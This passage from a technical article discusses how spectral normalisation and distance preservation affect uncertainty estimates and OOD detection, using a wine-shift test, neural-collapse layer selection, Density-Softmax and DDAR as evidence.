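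Weight decay is a limited control because it was a less effective regulariser than spectral normalisation on these tasks. It cut the squared prediction error of the first four methods by 9% to 36%, while spectral normalisation cut it by 52% to 62%. The networks with spectral normalisation may have better uncertainty estimates simply because they are more accurate.

Wizgall and colleagues address this with a regression that predicts how much a method's agreement with the posterior variance improves. Its inputs are the changes in preservation, prediction error and depth, and whether the network used spectral normalisation or weight decay. If spectral normalisation works through preservation, knowing that a network used it should not improve the prediction once the regression includes the change in preservation.

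For the two Laplace methods, gains were larger when distance preservation rose more. Each additional standard deviation of increase in preservation was associated with an additional gain of 0.40 standard deviations for last-layer Laplace and 0.51 for the version with a GP prior. The remaining effect of spectral normalisation was close to zero for both. Lower prediction error also contributed, but less. The relation held among the normalised networks alone, so a general difference between normalised networks and those with weight decay cannot explain it.

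There was no such relation among the normalised networks for DEUP or the evidential method, although DEUP's agreement with the posterior variance improved by 0.258, more than any other method's. So spectral normalisation improved four of the eight methods, and for two of them there is good evidence that it did so by preserving distances. Even for those two, the evidence is a correlation. Wizgall and colleagues could not set the amount of preservation directly, so something else that changes with it could be responsible.

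Last-layer Laplace is the most similar of the eight methods to SNGP, so the two successes matter more for SNGP than the other six results. They are the best available evidence that SNGP's theory describes a real effect.

Results across network depths strengthen the case that distance preservation produces the gains. Deeper plain networks preserved distances worse, with a rank correlation of −0.57, and spectral normalisation helped the Laplace methods more when the plain network was deeper. Wizgall and colleagues suggest that the constraint may be even more important in larger networks. If so, a transformer with dozens of residual connections should benefit more. But they tested no transformers, and their networks had no attention or normalisation layers. The tuning procedure also chose the depths, so deeper networks may have differed from shallow ones in other ways.

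These results need not conflict with the 2022 image results. In a table of measurements, the distance between two rows is a reasonable guide to how much their targets differ, and it is a better guide when the data come from simulated functions. The pixel distance between two photographs is a much poorer guide to how much their contents differ, as Postels and colleagues also suspected.

### Equal distance, different wine

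Wizgall and colleagues also tested OOD detection in a case where distance gives almost no help. They trained models on white wines, described by eleven chemical measurements, and checked whether the models were more uncertain about red wines than about white wines they had not seen. Most red wines are far from the white ones. In a second version of the test, they divided the wines into 20 ranges of Mahalanobis distance from the training data and kept equally many red and white wines in each. The table gives the AUROC:

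| Uncertainty score | All wines | Wines at equal distances |
|---|---|---|
| SNGP | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.933 | 0.424 |
| Last-layer Laplace with spectral normalisation | 0.982 | 0.580 |
| Mahalanobis distance between inputs | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Distance to the ten nearest training inputs | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Classifier trained to tell red from white | 0.997 | 0.954 |

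On all the wines, SNGP did slightly worse than a simple distance between the raw measurements, which needs no network. Once the distances were equal, SNGP did little better than chance. The ensemble also lost most of its ability to detect red wine, but it kept more than any other uncertainty method.

The remaining red wines were still less familiar, because they had combinations of values that are rare in white wines, such as little sulphur dioxide with high acidity. In the tasks with a GP as the source, the correct posterior variance was 36% higher for these red wines than for white wines at the same distances. The ensemble's uncertainty was 49% higher, while SNGP's was 15% lower.

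Ranking the wines by their correct posterior variance gives an AUROC of 0.643 in the GP tasks, and the ensemble reached 0.645. So the ensemble did about as well as a perfect estimate of this uncertainty would, and SNGP missed something it should have detected. The trained classifier's AUROC of 0.954 is the wrong standard here, because that classifier had seen labelled red wines.

Yet SNGP was better than the ensemble at estimating uncertainty overall. After Wizgall and colleagues accounted for distance, SNGP's uncertainty correlated at 0.76 with the correct posterior variance, compared with 0.37 for the ensemble's. SNGP reproduced how the uncertainty varies among the white wines but not how it rises for the red ones. A model that detects OOD inputs well may therefore not estimate epistemic uncertainty well, and vice versa. Across all methods, the ranking by OOD detection closely matched the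 ranking in the main benchmark when the test included all the wines, but matched it only weakly once distances were equal.

The two Laplace rows provide some evidence for distance preservation. Spectral normalisation raised the AUROC from 0.424 to 0.580 on the wines at equal distances, so it also helped to keep differences that the Mahalanobis distance does not capture. The score was still well below the ensemble's. Wizgall and colleagues caution that this is a single shift, with only 134 wines per class at equal distances, and that it illustrates the problem without establishing how general it is.

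### Reading an earlier layer

If preserving distances is useful but the constraint is troublesome, a developer can look for a layer that already preserves them. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025) do this with trained networks in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*. They fit a probabilistic model, such as a GP, to the output of an intermediate layer and leave the network unchanged.

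They choose the layer using *neural collapse*. When training continues after a classifier labels all its training examples correctly, the last layer's features for each class tend to shrink towards a single point, the class mean. The class means also spread out until they are equally far apart. Neural collapse is related to feature collapse, but it describes training examples of the same class, while feature collapse can affect any two inputs, including unfamiliar ones.

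For each layer, the method computes the share of the features' total variance that lies within classes, and the accuracy of a classifier that assigns each validation input to the nearest class mean. For two equally common classes with a single feature and means of −1 and 1, a standard deviation of 1 within each class gives a share of 0.5, and a standard deviation of 0.1 gives 0.01. Jimenez and Katzfuss treat a layer as collapsed if the share is below 0.2, which in this example means a standard deviation below 0.5. They pick the layer with the highest accuracy among those that have not collapsed. If that layer's share is close to the cutoff, they combine the layer with the next one.

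Jimenez and Katzfuss report that their method matches or exceeds single-pass methods that require special training, both at OOD detection and at estimating uncertainty on familiar data. The method also doesn't need residual connections. They say that VGG16, an older convolutional network without these connections, performs as well with their method as a ResNet-18 trained with spectral normalisation.

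If these results hold up, they count against the need for spectral normalisation, but not against distance preservation. Jimenez and Katzfuss explicitly look for a layer that already satisfies the bi-Lipschitz condition, so a defender of that condition could cite their success as evidence for it.

However, their test for such a layer does not establish a lower Lipschitz bound. A layer can have a high within-class share and still discard a measurement that hardly varies in the training data but would reveal an unfamiliar input. The method also compresses the chosen layer to its main directions of variation before fitting the model, which could discard the same information.

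### Dropping the lower bound

Ha Manh Bui and Anqi Liu's Density-Softmax keeps only the upper Lipschitz bound. It estimates the density of the training features and multiplies an input's logits by that density, scaled so that it is at most 1. In a two-class model whose logits differ by 4, the confidence is 0.98 if the scaled density is 1, 0.73 if it is 0.25, and 0.5 if it is 0. A density near zero brings the prediction all the way to uniform, which a finite variance in SNGP's formula cannot do. Bui and Liu report that Density-Softmax is competitive with leading methods on uncertainty and robustness and needs less computation at test time.

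An upper bound alone provides part of the protection that the theory attributes to both bounds. If the Lipschitz constant is 1, features that are 5 apart must come from inputs that are at least 5 apart. An input close to the training data therefore can't end up far from it in feature space, which protects against false alarms. The upper bound does not prevent feature collapse, in which a distant input ends up among the training features. Such an input has high density, so Density-Softmax leaves its confidence unchanged.

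Good results without a lower bound suggest that the bound is unnecessary on the datasets tested, so a developer who tests only on similar data would have little reason to add one. These results do not prove that the features had collapsed, because the network may have kept the relevant differences on its own, as the GP-only networks of 2022 may have done.

DDAR (discriminant distance-aware representation), a 2024 method, relaxes the Lipschitz constraint and relies on *prototypes*, learned reference points in feature space. The output layer receives an input's similarity to each prototype instead of its features, and training encourages the prototypes to stay distinct. Its developers, Zhang, Das and Kumar, claim that the method overcomes feature collapse and report better results than earlier uncertainty methods on several benchmarks.

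Training with prototypes can lead the hidden layers to keep more information, but prototypes cannot restore what those layers have discarded, because two inputs with the same features have the same similarity to each prototype. If DDAR detects an unfamiliar input, its hidden layers must have given that input different features from the familiar ones. DDAR's success is therefore compatible with the view that a network has to preserve some distances, and challenges only the stronger claim that it has to preserve all of them.
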